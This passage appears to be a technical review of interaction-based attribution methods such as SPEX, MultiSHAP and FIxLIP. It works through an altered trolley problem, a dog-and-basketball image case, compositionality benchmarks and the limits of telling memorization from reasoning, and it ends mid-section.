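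A low R² often indicates such failures, but a surrogate can also miss an important interaction and still have a high R². Suppose one word adds 1 to the score, and a group of five other words adds 1 only when all five are present. Both effects are equally important in the full prompt. Across random masks, the single word produces a variance of 0.25 and the group only 0.03, because all five words appear together in just one mask out of 32. A surrogate that misses the group would still have an R² of about 0.89. For a group of ten words, it would be above 0.99. An explanation of reasoning would be most valuable for problems that require many premises at once, but on these problems a surrogate can fit random masks extremely well and still miss how the premises combine.

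## The language case: an altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version with no dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the five people, you are near a lever that can switch its direction, and pulling the lever might strain you because you haven't stretched. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The right answer is "True", since nobody is in danger unless someone pulls the lever. The model answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

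This is the only closed model in the SPEX paper, and the version dates from July 2024. Kang and colleagues took the idea from Williams and Huckle, who in 2024 published a set of easy problems that language models get wrong. A coin flip would have been right half the time, so the model wasn't guessing, and something in the prompt pushed it toward "False".

### From answers to scores

Kang and colleagues instructed the model to reply only "True" or "False" and warned that any other answer would count as wrong. They then replaced words of the 47-word story with the placeholder for unknown words, but left the true-or-false question intact. The phrase "pull the lever" therefore always appeared at the end of the prompt, even when they had replaced "pulling" and "lever" in the story.

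The score was the logprob of "True" minus the logprob of "False", so a positive score favors the right answer. The paper's main text describes it more loosely as the logit for "true". If the model gave no other answers and Kang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, an error rate of 92.1 percent corresponds to a score of ln(0.079/0.921), or about −2.5. The two answers are equally likely at zero, so any explanation of the error has to account for a shift of at least 2.5 toward "False".

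### What SHAP and SPEX blamed

SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". The last sentence, about the strain of pulling the lever, seemed to help the model answer correctly.

SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words are central to the original dilemma, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model "may be over-fit". If so, it learned the famous version so thoroughly that it answers that version instead of the altered one.

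"Pulling" appears only in the last sentence, which SHAP credited with helping. Both findings can be right, because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever but also contains a word that makes the story resemble the original. A single score per word merges these two effects, so the interaction adds information here.

How much it adds is unclear, because the paper gives no surrogate fit for this prompt. The average fit was 0.58 for a different model on DROP paragraphs of similar length (32 to 63 words). If the fit was that low here, the surrogate leaves a large part of the model's behavior on masked versions of the story unexplained.

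### Replacing the four words

In their 2026 follow-up, Butler and colleagues tested the two explanations by rewording the story. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the model's answer, but when they replaced all four words, the failure rate fell to nearly zero.

This is better evidence than the attribution itself. The reworded story describes the same situation as before and contains no placeholders, so the result can't be a reaction to strange input. But Butler and colleagues don't give exact failure rates or the number of responses. They also don't list the synonyms for "pulling" and "lever" or say whether "pull the lever" in the question changed too. Nor do they report replacing four other words for comparison, so rewording the story this heavily might have helped whichever words they chose.

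The result also doesn't fit the simplest reading of the interaction, that the model falls back on the original puzzle only when all four words are present. In that case, replacing "trolley" alone should have fixed the error. To see what would fit, suppose that recognizing the original puzzle lowers the score by 1, that nothing else matters, and that replacing a word works like hiding it.

| The model recognizes the puzzle if the story contains | Fourth-order interaction | Effect of replacing both occurrences of "trolley" |
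|---|---|---|
| all four words | −1 | error disappears |
| at least three of them | +3 | error disappears |
| at least two of them | −3 | error remains |
| at least one of them | +1 | error remains |

Only the third rule gives both a negative interaction and an error that persists when "trolley" is changed to "tram". It also predicts that the error would remain if only "pulling" and "lever" were replaced, but Butler and colleagues don't report that test. Alternatively, "tram" may be so close in meaning to "trolley" that the model still associates it with the puzzle, in which case replacing the word would not have the same effect as hiding it. Under either explanation, it is too simple to say that these four words together cause the error.

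A right answer after the rewording also does not prove that the model understood the story. Once it no longer recognized the puzzle, it may have answered "True" only because the last sentence is a warning against pulling the lever. Ruling this out would require testing the same synonyms in a story where pulling the lever is clearly right.

### The same mistake in Llama 3.2 3B

Kang and colleagues also gave the altered problem to Llama 3.2 3B, the small open-weight model from their benchmarks. It answered correctly in 11.8 percent of 1,000 trials, not much better than GPT-4o mini's 7.9 percent, but the two models' attributions looked quite different.

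For Llama, SHAP gave its most negative scores to later words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative individual scores to many words in the last sentence. It also found a notable third-order interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", and a strong negative interaction between "trolley" and the opening word "A". This last interaction is hard to explain as reasoning. It might reflect how the puzzle usually begins or result from masking the first word of the prompt.

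The SPEX scores suggested that the last sentence was lowering Llama's accuracy, although it gives a reason for the correct answer. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. If this figure also comes from 1,000 trials, the rise is more than five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The model was still wrong almost four times out of five, so the sentence explains only a small part of the failure. The test is also weak evidence on whether SPEX is better than SHAP, because the removed sentence contains "pulling", one of the words SHAP had already identified as harmful.

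Two models can therefore make the same mistake in response to different parts of the prompt, so an explanation of GPT-4o mini's error may not apply to other models that give the same answer.

### A failure of abstraction

The abstract of the SPEX paper says that the method's explanations "demonstrate abstract reasoning" in closed-source models, which is the wrong description of this case. A model reasoning abstractly would apply a simple rule, that there is no reason to divert a vehicle that threatens nobody, whether the story calls the vehicle a trolley or a tram. GPT-4o mini's answer changed with the vocabulary while the facts stayed the same. This suggests that the model relied on familiar wording in this one prompt, which is a failure of abstraction. The body of the paper more accurately describes the case as debugging an incorrect response.

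Over-fitting is a plausible reason for the failure, but Kang and colleagues could observe only the model's responses, not its training. The answer format may also have contributed to some of the errors. To say that you should leave the lever alone, the model has to answer "True" to a negative statement, with no room to work through it first. But if the synonym test kept the same format, the format can't be the main cause, because the failures almost vanished in that test.

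The words might also trigger a learned attitude to moral dilemmas rather than a memorized text. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that the phrasing of the question strongly affects how the larger GPT-4o handles the ordinary trolley problem. The model often refused for safety reasons when asked "Should I…?", but when asked whether the act was morally permissible, it gave the utilitarian answer, to sacrifice one person for five, 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini couldn't refuse without breaking its instructions, so refusals don't explain its error. But a model trained to favor saving lives might answer "pull the lever" to anything that looks like a trolley problem, and the synonym test can't distinguish this from memorization.

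The same interaction might also disappear if the prompt changed slightly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares interactions in open-weight models before and after trivial changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In its case studies, 60 to 80 percent of the important interactions changed sign or changed greatly in size even when the model's answer stayed the same. One interaction among four words fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Interactions among many words were the least stable. The paper uses Möbius-style interactions, which are noisier than the coefficients SPEX estimates, so the trolley result may be steadier than these figures suggest. Repeating the analysis with a few rephrased instructions would have shown whether the interaction persists.

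### Altered puzzles in newer models

Larger tests make the over-fitting explanation more credible. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 got the easy version right, but it did so by adapting the proof for the hard one rather than pairing the chameleons.

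For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues kept the logic of the easy version but changed the setting. The chameleons, for instance, became soccer fans who switch teams. This resembles the synonym test on a much larger scale. Every model did better in the new setting, with accuracy rising from 33 to 52 percent for GPT-4o and from 75 to 80 percent for o3, a reasoning model. Familiar wording therefore accounts for some of the failures but not all, since GPT-4o still got nearly half of the easy puzzles wrong in the new setting.

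*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for memorization. It pairs 30 riddles with altered versions that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, all run without extended reasoning, solved 84.9 percent of the real riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones.

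Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorization by showing each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76). The trolley study did not include this test, which would have been easy to run because it requires only text from the model.

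*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning models that Malek and colleagues also tested scored lower here than in that study. Some variants are new riddles rather than trivial questions, such as one in which a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet, apparently because it is bald. The scores may therefore understate how well the models notice a change.

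| Test | Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | GPT-4o | near perfect for the leading models | 29.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | | 54.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 58.4% |
| | o3 | | 59.7% |

Newer models mostly handle altered puzzles much better than GPT-4o, but the improvement is uneven. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent right overall and its accuracy fell the least on the altered versions, while Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, had one of the largest drops. Neither model used extended reasoning, which seems to matter a good deal on such puzzles. In the comparison by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other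 ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Tang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on *BrainBench*, a set of 100 easy questions that contain traps, most of which are not altered classics. GPT-4o mini scored 39.7 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored 80.3 percent. On this benchmark, reasoning added only about three points for each of the newer models, and it made some kinds of question harder. Tang had no formal human baseline, so it is unclear how far 80 percent is from ordinary human performance.

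The trolley result comes from a model that its successors have far surpassed. None of these tests included GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. But the tire question from Li and colleagues showed that such failures still occurred in July 2026.

### Other attributions on closed language models

Other researchers have computed attributions for closed language models, but they scored single features. Rauba and colleagues scored the words of a prompt to GPT-4 and other models, and *Answering the persona, not the person* ranked the attributes that influenced GPT-5 mini's survey answers.

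*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) scores the documents that an AI search engine retrieves, with the aim of paying publishers for their contributions. The method needs no logprobs, and the paper tests it with GPT-4.1 nano, among other models. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. The value of a group of documents is the weighted sum of its best rating for each point. If two documents support a point with ratings of 0.6 and 0.9, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better one gets the remaining 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.6.

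The method yields one score per document, and its formula fixes the interactions in advance. For the two documents above, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.6. An interaction can never be positive, so the method can't detect when a model needed two documents together to establish a point. MaxShapley also never reruns the search model with documents missing. It measures how well the documents support the answer, which the model may have produced from memory. Patel and colleagues did rerun the model on every subset of documents for their brute-force comparison, but they used the results only for Shapley values.

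Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring interactions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a Bank of England survey while playing people of different ages, incomes and regions. The prompt gave recent inflation rates for food and restaurants, for energy, and for everything else. To "hide" one of these rates, they replaced it with its long-run average, so energy inflation of 88 percent became 4.2 percent. This keeps the prompt natural, but it measures the effect of an unusual number compared with a normal one, not the effect of having the information at all. The model picked a range for current inflation from a list, and they converted its choice into a number, so they needed only the model's text output.

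They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was especially sensitive to food prices, as people are. They also compared each Shapley value with the effect of changing one rate while the others stayed at their averages. The two sometimes differed, which they took as a sign of important interactions, but they didn't measure the interactions separately. They could have done so without new queries, because exact Shapley values for three features already require all eight combinations. But the answer scale would have complicated the result, because its highest option, "more than 15%", counted as 15.5. If high energy prices alone brought the model near that limit, high food prices could add little, and the two would look redundant even if the model had treated them as separate reasons to expect inflation.

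## The vision-language case: a dog, a basketball and the relation between them

In their second case study, Kang and colleagues explained a correct answer from the open-weight model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. They gave the model an image of a dog playing with a basketball and asked, "What is shown in this image?" It replied, "A dog playing with a basketball."

They divided the image into a 6 × 8 grid, blurred cells to hide them, and used the log-probability of that exact reply as the score. SPEX needs as many queries for 48 features as for 64, but Kang and colleagues don't report how many queries they used or how well the surrogate fit for this image, so it is unclear how much of the model's behavior the surrogate captured.

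SHAP gave high scores to the cells containing the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between dog cells and ball cells, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues plausibly interpret the negative interactions as redundancy. They also conclude from the positive interactions that the model recognizes the two objects and understands that the dog is playing with the ball, but they do not give enough support for this conclusion.

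### What the positive interaction rules out

The score sums the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, so the interaction would be zero if the dog cells affected only the word "dog" and the ball cells affected only "basketball". The positive interaction shows that at least one word depended on both objects. The log-probability scale is unlikely to have created this interaction, because it tends to make supporting features look redundant.

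But the word that depended on both objects need not have been "playing". Suppose the model assigned these probabilities to the three main words (the numbers are invented):

| Cells visible | "dog" after "A" | "playing" after "A dog" | "basketball" after "A dog playing with a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and ball | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| dog only | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| ball only | 0.2% | 20% | 50% |
| neither | 2% | 20% | 5% |
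| **Interaction in log-probability** | **+2.17** | **0** | **0** |

With only the ball visible, the model tends to start with "A basketball", so "dog" is a tenth as likely as when both objects are hidden. With the dog visible, the dog is the obvious subject, and showing the ball hardly changes the probability of "dog". This competition over which object to mention first is enough to produce an interaction of ln(0.70 × 0.02) − ln(0.80 × 0.002) = 2.17, even though the model is no more likely to write "playing" when both objects are visible.

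Scoring a fixed sentence causes another problem, because the text can reveal an object that has been blurred in the image. When the dog is blurred, the model still receives the words "A dog" when it scores "playing", and "A dog playing with a" when it scores "basketball". Suppose the model gives "playing" a probability of 40 percent when the image and text together indicate both a dog and a ball, and 10 percent when they indicate only a dog. Blurring the dog then doesn't change the probability of "playing", because the sentence already mentions the dog. The interaction on that word is zero even though the model combines the two objects. The score can therefore miss a relation that the model uses, as well as show an interaction where there is none.

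Kang and colleagues could have calculated the interaction for each word without extra queries, because the interaction for the whole sentence is the sum of the interactions for its tokens, and the model already computes every token's logprob. A large positive interaction on "playing" would support their conclusion much better than the total does. It still wouldn't prove it, since a model might write "playing" whenever an image contains a dog and a ball, even if the dog is asleep.

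### Interactions between words and image patches

Kang and colleagues masked the image but not the question. Two other methods from 2025 mask both, so they can measure whether a word matters more when a particular part of the image is visible.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, score each pair of an image patch i and a text token j:

Φ(i, j) = Σ over all sets S without i and j of [|S|! (N − |S| − 2)! / (2(N − 1)!)] × [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)]

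N is the total number of patches and tokens. The last bracket is the pairwise interaction against a background S, and the weights give every background size the same total influence. The formula also divides by 2, which doesn't change the sign of any value. Wang and Wang estimate Φ by averaging over 128 random backgrounds. Their published algorithm draws these uniformly, which would estimate the Banzhaf interaction instead, although they also mention sampling by background size.

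They hid image patches by setting them to zero and hid words by replacing them with a mask token. For questions about images, they used ViLT, a small model that picks an answer from a fixed list, and GestaltMML, which diagnoses rare genetic diseases from photographs of faces. They also used CLIP to match images with captions. Each image had 49 patches. With a question of ten tokens, the published algorithm makes about 47,000 model calls, or about 20,000 if it reuses repeated masks, which is practical with a small local model but expensive with a commercial one.

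Wang and Wang summarize each example by its synergy ratio, the share of the total interaction strength that is positive. The average was 0.515 for ordinary questions, 0.517 for the diagnoses, and 0.558 and 0.537 for two sets of captions. Random noise would give a ratio of about 0.5, so we can learn little from these averages about how the models combine images and text. The ratio also doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41. The highest ratio among the ten published examples, 0.62, was for an answer that Wang and Wang count as wrong.

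Wang and Wang use that example to show confidence driven by an irrelevant background. The question was "What color is the top of the bottle in the fridge?" The bottle had a white cap, but the model answered "orange". The strongest positive interactions involved colorful objects lower in the fridge, which Wang and Wang blame for the error.

This would be a good use of interaction attribution, but the published details conflict. A caption in the supplement gives the model's answer as "white" and marks it incorrect, though white is the right answer. Wang and Wang also describe the score f as the logit of the predicted answer but then define that answer as the correct one, so it is unclear which answer f measures. If f measured support for "white", positive interactions with the colorful objects would have pushed the model toward the right answer. The case shows how an attribution could reveal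 that a model answered for a bad reason, but it is weak evidence that ViLT did so.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP for models such as CLIP, which convert an image and a caption into separate vectors and score the match by cosine similarity. FIxLIP fits this surrogate:

predicted f(S) = e₀ + Σ over features i in S of eᵢ + Σ over pairs {i, j} in S of eᵢⱼ

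The features are image patches and caption tokens, and the pairs can be two patches, two tokens or one of each. The fit minimizes the average squared error over random masks that keep each feature with probability p. Setting p to 0.5 weights all masks equally, while setting it to 0.7 gives more weight to masks that keep more features and so leave the input more natural.

A feature's single score is its individual effect eᵢ plus p times the sum of its interactions. In the earlier dog-and-ball example with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 4, the dog has an individual effect of 1 and an interaction of 2 with the ball. At p = 0.5, its single score is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as its Banzhaf value. At p = 0.7, the score rises to 2.4 because the ball is present more often.

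FIxLIP saves a lot of computation by processing images and captions separately. For example, 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions require 3,072 encoder runs but give about 2.1 million similarity scores, because every image can be paired with every caption. Baniecki and colleagues used samples of about this size. Separate processing isn't possible in a model like LLaVA, which processes the image and the text together.

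To test whether the interactions link words to the right objects, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and wrote a caption naming several of the objects. They measured the share of the interaction strength that had the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. With four named objects, FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on CLIP, compared with 0.37 for Shapley values and 0.25 for random scores. XCLIP, which considers only word–patch pairs, scored higher, at 0.92. However, FIxLIP did well at finding which parts of the input raise or lower the similarity most, while XCLIP did poorly.

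In one of their examples, pairwise scores showed that the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar". A map of important patches would have highlighted the sign without showing which word it matched.

| | SPEX image case | MultiSHAP | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features masked | 48 image cells | Image patches and text tokens | Image patches and text tokens |
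| Interactions | Groups of up to about five cells | One patch with one token | Any pair |
| Score | Log-probability of a fixed reply | Logit of an answer, or image–caption similarity | Image–caption similarity |
| Models tested | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | ViLT, GestaltMML, CLIP | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP-2 |
| What the model must return | Logprobs of supplied text | Logits or similarity scores | Similarity scores, plus separate vectors for the faster version |

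Neither MultiSHAP nor FIxLIP could directly test Kang and colleagues' conclusion, because both measure interactions only between pairs of features, and linking the word "playing" to both the dog and the ball takes an interaction among at least three. SPEX can find interactions among larger groups, so a researcher could use it to look for this one by masking both the image cells and the words of a question such as "Is the dog playing with the ball?"

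### Benchmarks that keep the objects and change the relation

Benchmarks of visual compositionality use captions that differ in how the parts fit together, to catch models that only detect objects. Winoground (2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) discusses caption pairs of this kind, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people".

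A model passes an item under the usual group score if it prefers the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Suppose a model gives these similarity scores, and each caption belongs to the image with the same number:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Image 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The model fails because caption 1 scores higher with image 2 than with image 1. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that this is too harsh. Its matching score passes the model if the right pairing has the higher total, and here 0.60 + 0.80 is more than 0.50 + 0.65. This is equivalent to checking whether the pairwise interaction between the choice of image and the choice of caption, 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.65 + 0.80, is positive. The group score also fails a model that gives one image or one caption higher scores throughout.

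GPT-4.1, a closed model, scored 69.75 percent on Winoground by the group score and 91.38 percent by the matching score. Part of the increase comes from the matching score being easier to pass by chance, since a model that assigns scores at random passes one item in two, compared with one in six for the group score. Zhu and colleagues describe the higher figure as the first to surpass the estimated human performance of 85.5 percent. They justify the comparison by saying that a model fine-tuned on its own matchings would also pass the group score. The claim is too strong because the human estimate did not have this advantage.

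A different weakness of Winoground's images is that the two in a pair can differ in setting, layout and style as well as in the relation, because they were chosen from a photo library to fit their captions. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) estimates that about 97 percent of the pixels differ between paired images in Winoground and similar benchmarks. Its own benchmark contains 1,776 pairs in which an image generator made a single edit to a scene, such as turning a red tin blue, and only about 8 percent of the pixels differ.

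Delisle and Perona tested 22 CLIP-type models, and the best passed 13.9 percent of the items, below the 16.7 percent expected by chance. The models passed between 17 and 52 percent of the items when one object changed color, whereas all but one passed at most 5.8 percent when two objects swapped colors. This suggests that the models detect the colors but often fail to connect them to the right objects. Delisle and Perona make the stronger claim that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. Scores below chance don't prove this, because a model that always prefers the same caption regardless of the image would fail every item.

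SugarCrepe (2023) keeps the image fixed and has the model choose between a correct caption and an altered one. The alteration replaces, swaps or adds an object or attribute, or replaces a relation. Many altered captions are easy to spot without the image. According to *Where Compositionality Hides*, caption length alone identifies the right answer about 99 percent of the time when the alteration adds something. Length is nearly useless for replaced relations, at 54 percent, but plausibility can still help, because a caption like "The grass is eating the horse" is unlikely for any photo.

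Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, measured the size of this problem by giving models only the two captions and choosing the caption with the higher average logprob per token. Their best text-only model got 82.4 percent right overall, compared with 72.9 percent for a version of CLIP that also received the images. Even on replaced relations, the text-only model scored 81.6 percent, 12 points more than CLIP.

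*MLLMCLIP* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the LLaVA model from the dog-and-basketball case on SugarCrepe, under its other name, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. The model chose the right caption 95.6 percent of the time when that caption came first and 74.3 percent when it came second. Its average of 85.0 percent is barely higher than the score of Udandarao and colleagues' model, which was given no images. SugarCrepe therefore offers little independent evidence that this LLaVA model understands relations. Small open models from 2025 and 2026 depend less on caption order and average between 92 and 95 percent.

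| Test | Model | Score | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | SigLIP-2 SO400M | 15.2% | 16.7% | Delisle and Perona |
| | GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 16.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Winoground, matching score | GPT-4.1 | 91.4% | 50% | Zhu and colleagues |
| SugarCrepe | Best model without images | 82.4% | 50% | Udandarao and colleagues |
| | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 50% | Kim and colleagues |
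| | Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.5% | 50% | Kim and colleagues |
| CompoSET | SigLIP-2 SO400M | 13.9% | 16.7% | Delisle and Perona |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | about 6% | Delisle and Perona |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0% | about 6% | Delisle and Perona |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | about 6% | Delisle and Perona |

Delisle and Perona tested the three closed models at the bottom of the table on a smaller, 200-item version of CompoSET. These models returned no similarity scores, so each item instead required four choices between two options. Four independent guesses would all be right one time in 16, so the chance level is lower than for the CLIP-type models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored clearly above chance but still failed more than half of the items. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and results from older models are a poor guide to how well those would do.

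A high score on any of these benchmarks shows that a model can often tell relations apart, but not which parts of the image it used, so a score can't replace an attribution.

### What a study of a closed model would need

No study appears to have measured interactions in a closed vision-language model. Wang and Wang describe MultiSHAP as suitable for closed models but did not test it on any. The nearest work is *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), which covers both commercial and open models and needs only their inputs and outputs. PixelSHAP uses a separate program to outline the objects in an image, then hides objects and computes a Shapley value for each. This gives the dog and the ball one score each but does not measure their joint effect.

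Kang and colleagues' score would have to change because chat interfaces generally don't return the log-probability of a sentence the researcher supplies. Zhu and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1 whether an image showed a given caption and used the probability of "Yes". They chose GPT-4.1 because it was the latest GPT model available to them that returned log-probabilities. If a model returns only text, a researcher could count the "yes" answers.

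A yes-or-no question would avoid the problem of scoring "playing" after "A dog". But the caption "a dog playing with a basketball" is false if either object is missing, so a model that only checks for both objects could show a strong positive interaction. The question "Does this image show a dog and a basketball?" might give almost the same result.

A better test would be to have the model choose between two captions that mention the same objects, such as "The dog is playing with the basketball" and "The dog is lying next to the basketball". Recognizing the objects then no longer favors either caption. f(S) would be the logprob of the letter for the "playing" caption minus the logprob of the letter for the "lying" caption. Each masked image needs two queries, with the captions in opposite orders, because models can strongly prefer one position. When Delisle and Perona asked Gemini 2.5 Flash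 to pick the right image for a caption, it was correct 76.5 percent of the time when the right image came first and 30 percent when it came second. Averaging f(S) over the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position.

This would explain how the model chooses between descriptions, which is slightly different from the behavior in Kang and colleagues' study, where the model wrote a description unprompted. The model might also be able to answer from the dog's pose alone. If a leaping dog is enough for it to choose "playing", the dog will have a high individual score and its interaction with the ball may be small, even though the model answers correctly.

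The cost depends mostly on the number of features. For a grid of 48 cells, the largest budget that Butler and colleagues tested for ProxySPEX, 8n log₂(n), comes to 2,145 masks, or 4,290 queries with both caption orders. Without logprobs, ten responses to each query would cost about $690 at the earlier estimate of 1.6 cents per response, plus image processing. PixelSHAP would treat the dog, the ball and the background as three features, which leaves only eight masks. The researcher could then measure every interaction directly, and 100 responses per mask in each caption order would cost about $26 plus image processing.

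## What an interaction can and cannot show about compositional reasoning

An interaction between two parts of an input shows that the effect of one part on the model's score depended on the other. That is enough to refute some claims about how a model works. Suppose an AI search assistant answers a question from two documents, A and B, and someone claims that it weighs them separately. The score would then be the sum of two amounts:

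f(S) = g(the part of S in A) + h(the part of S in B)

If the effects of the two documents added up, every interaction that includes features from both documents would be zero. An interaction that is clearly larger than the noise, and that persists under a second way of hiding text, therefore refutes this claim on the scale of f. Marginal attributions can't refute it, because they assign a score to each feature whether or not the effects add up.

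Compositional reasoning often produces joint dependence of this kind, but so do other ways of arriving at an answer.

### Recovering the sentences that people marked

The best evidence that SPEX finds meaningful interactions comes from HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences in the source articles that each answer requires. Kang and colleagues tested whether the strongest interactions in Llama 3.2 3B's responses consisted of those sentences:

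recovery = (1/10) × Σ over the ten strongest interactions Sᵢ of |S* ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

S* is the set of marked sentences, so an interaction's score is the share of its sentences that people had marked. SPEX was compared with Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which list every interaction, here up to the third order because no question needed more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest recovery at every number of queries and came close to its best result with few queries. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. A text of that length has 341,376 possible triples, so the match was not luck, although Kang and colleagues chose which example to show.

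A method can score well on this metric without ever finding the complete set of sentences that the answer requires. If people marked sentences 4, 19 and 63, an interaction between 4 and 19 scores 1 even though it lacks 63, while an interaction among all three plus an unmarked sentence scores only 0.75. The formula also does not use the signs of interactions, so two marked sentences that duplicate each other count as much as two that the model needs together. If people marked only two sentences, only three sets contain no unmarked sentence (each marked sentence alone, and the pair), so the best possible list of ten interactions averages about 0.77.

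The annotations record which sentences a person would need to answer each question. Llama may have known some answers from training, or guessed them from a clue in one sentence, and a method that correctly revealed this would score lower. Still, SPEX had no access to the annotations, so the agreement is decent evidence that the model often used the right sentences together, but it doesn't show how the model combined them. For example, if one sentence names the director of a film and another gives the director's birthplace, an interaction between them doesn't show whether the model went from the film to the director to the birthplace.

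### Two models with identical interactions

A memorized pattern and a general rule can produce the same interaction, which is the main argument against reading more into one. For example, a prompt might be "Ann is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cal. Is Ann taller than Cal?" The two premises are the features, and the question stays in every version of the prompt. The score f is 1 if the model's answer is "yes" and 0 if its answer is "can't tell."

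One model applies a rule, answering "yes" if the visible premises form a chain from the first person in the question to the second. The other has memorized this puzzle and answers "yes" only if both premises appear word for word.

| Premises in the prompt | Rule model | Lookup model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Ann is taller than Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Ben is taller than Cal | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
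| **Interaction between the premises** | **1** | **1** |
| New puzzle: Dora is taller than Eve, Eve is taller than Finn | 1 | 0 |

Möbius coefficients, Fourier coefficients, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are all computed from the first four rows, which are the same for both models. More queries, a better search algorithm or higher-order interactions would not distinguish the models, and a single surrogate could fit both perfectly on those rows. The models differ only on the new puzzle, which no mask of the original prompt can produce.

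Masking misses shortcuts that need the same parts of the input as the rule does, but it exposes cruder ones. For example, a model that answers "yes" to any question about whether Ann is taller than Cal would still do so with both premises hidden, so the interaction would be zero.

No model has memorized every puzzle. If the names and the relation are unusual enough, a lookup is implausible, and a strong interaction between the premises becomes better evidence of a rule. For a famous puzzle such as the trolley problem, memorization is the more likely explanation. Deciding between a lookup and a rule therefore depends mostly on how familiar the input is, which the attribution doesn't measure. Real models may also fall between the two, for example by chaining "taller than" correctly but failing with a rarer relation.

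Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, tried to separate memorization from reasoning by comparing interactions with and without a premise. In one example, the premise is that Caren works at a school as a teacher, and the model has to complete "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". They count interactions that exist without the premise as memorization, and changes that the premise brings as in-context reasoning. They exclude from in-context reasoning any effects that depend on logically irrelevant text, such as an added remark that John likes singing.

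This definition gives the wrong result for the lookup model in the puzzle about Ann. Both models score 0 without the premises, so if the lookup model ignores irrelevant additions, the whole effect of 1 would count as reasoning in both. Lou and colleagues focus on this contrast because they see no clear boundary between memorization and reasoning in general. They argue that a model also has to memorize the logic it reasons with. Ren and colleagues, who proved that interactions are sparse under certain conditions, list distinguishing memorization from reasoning as an open challenge.

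### Who bites whom

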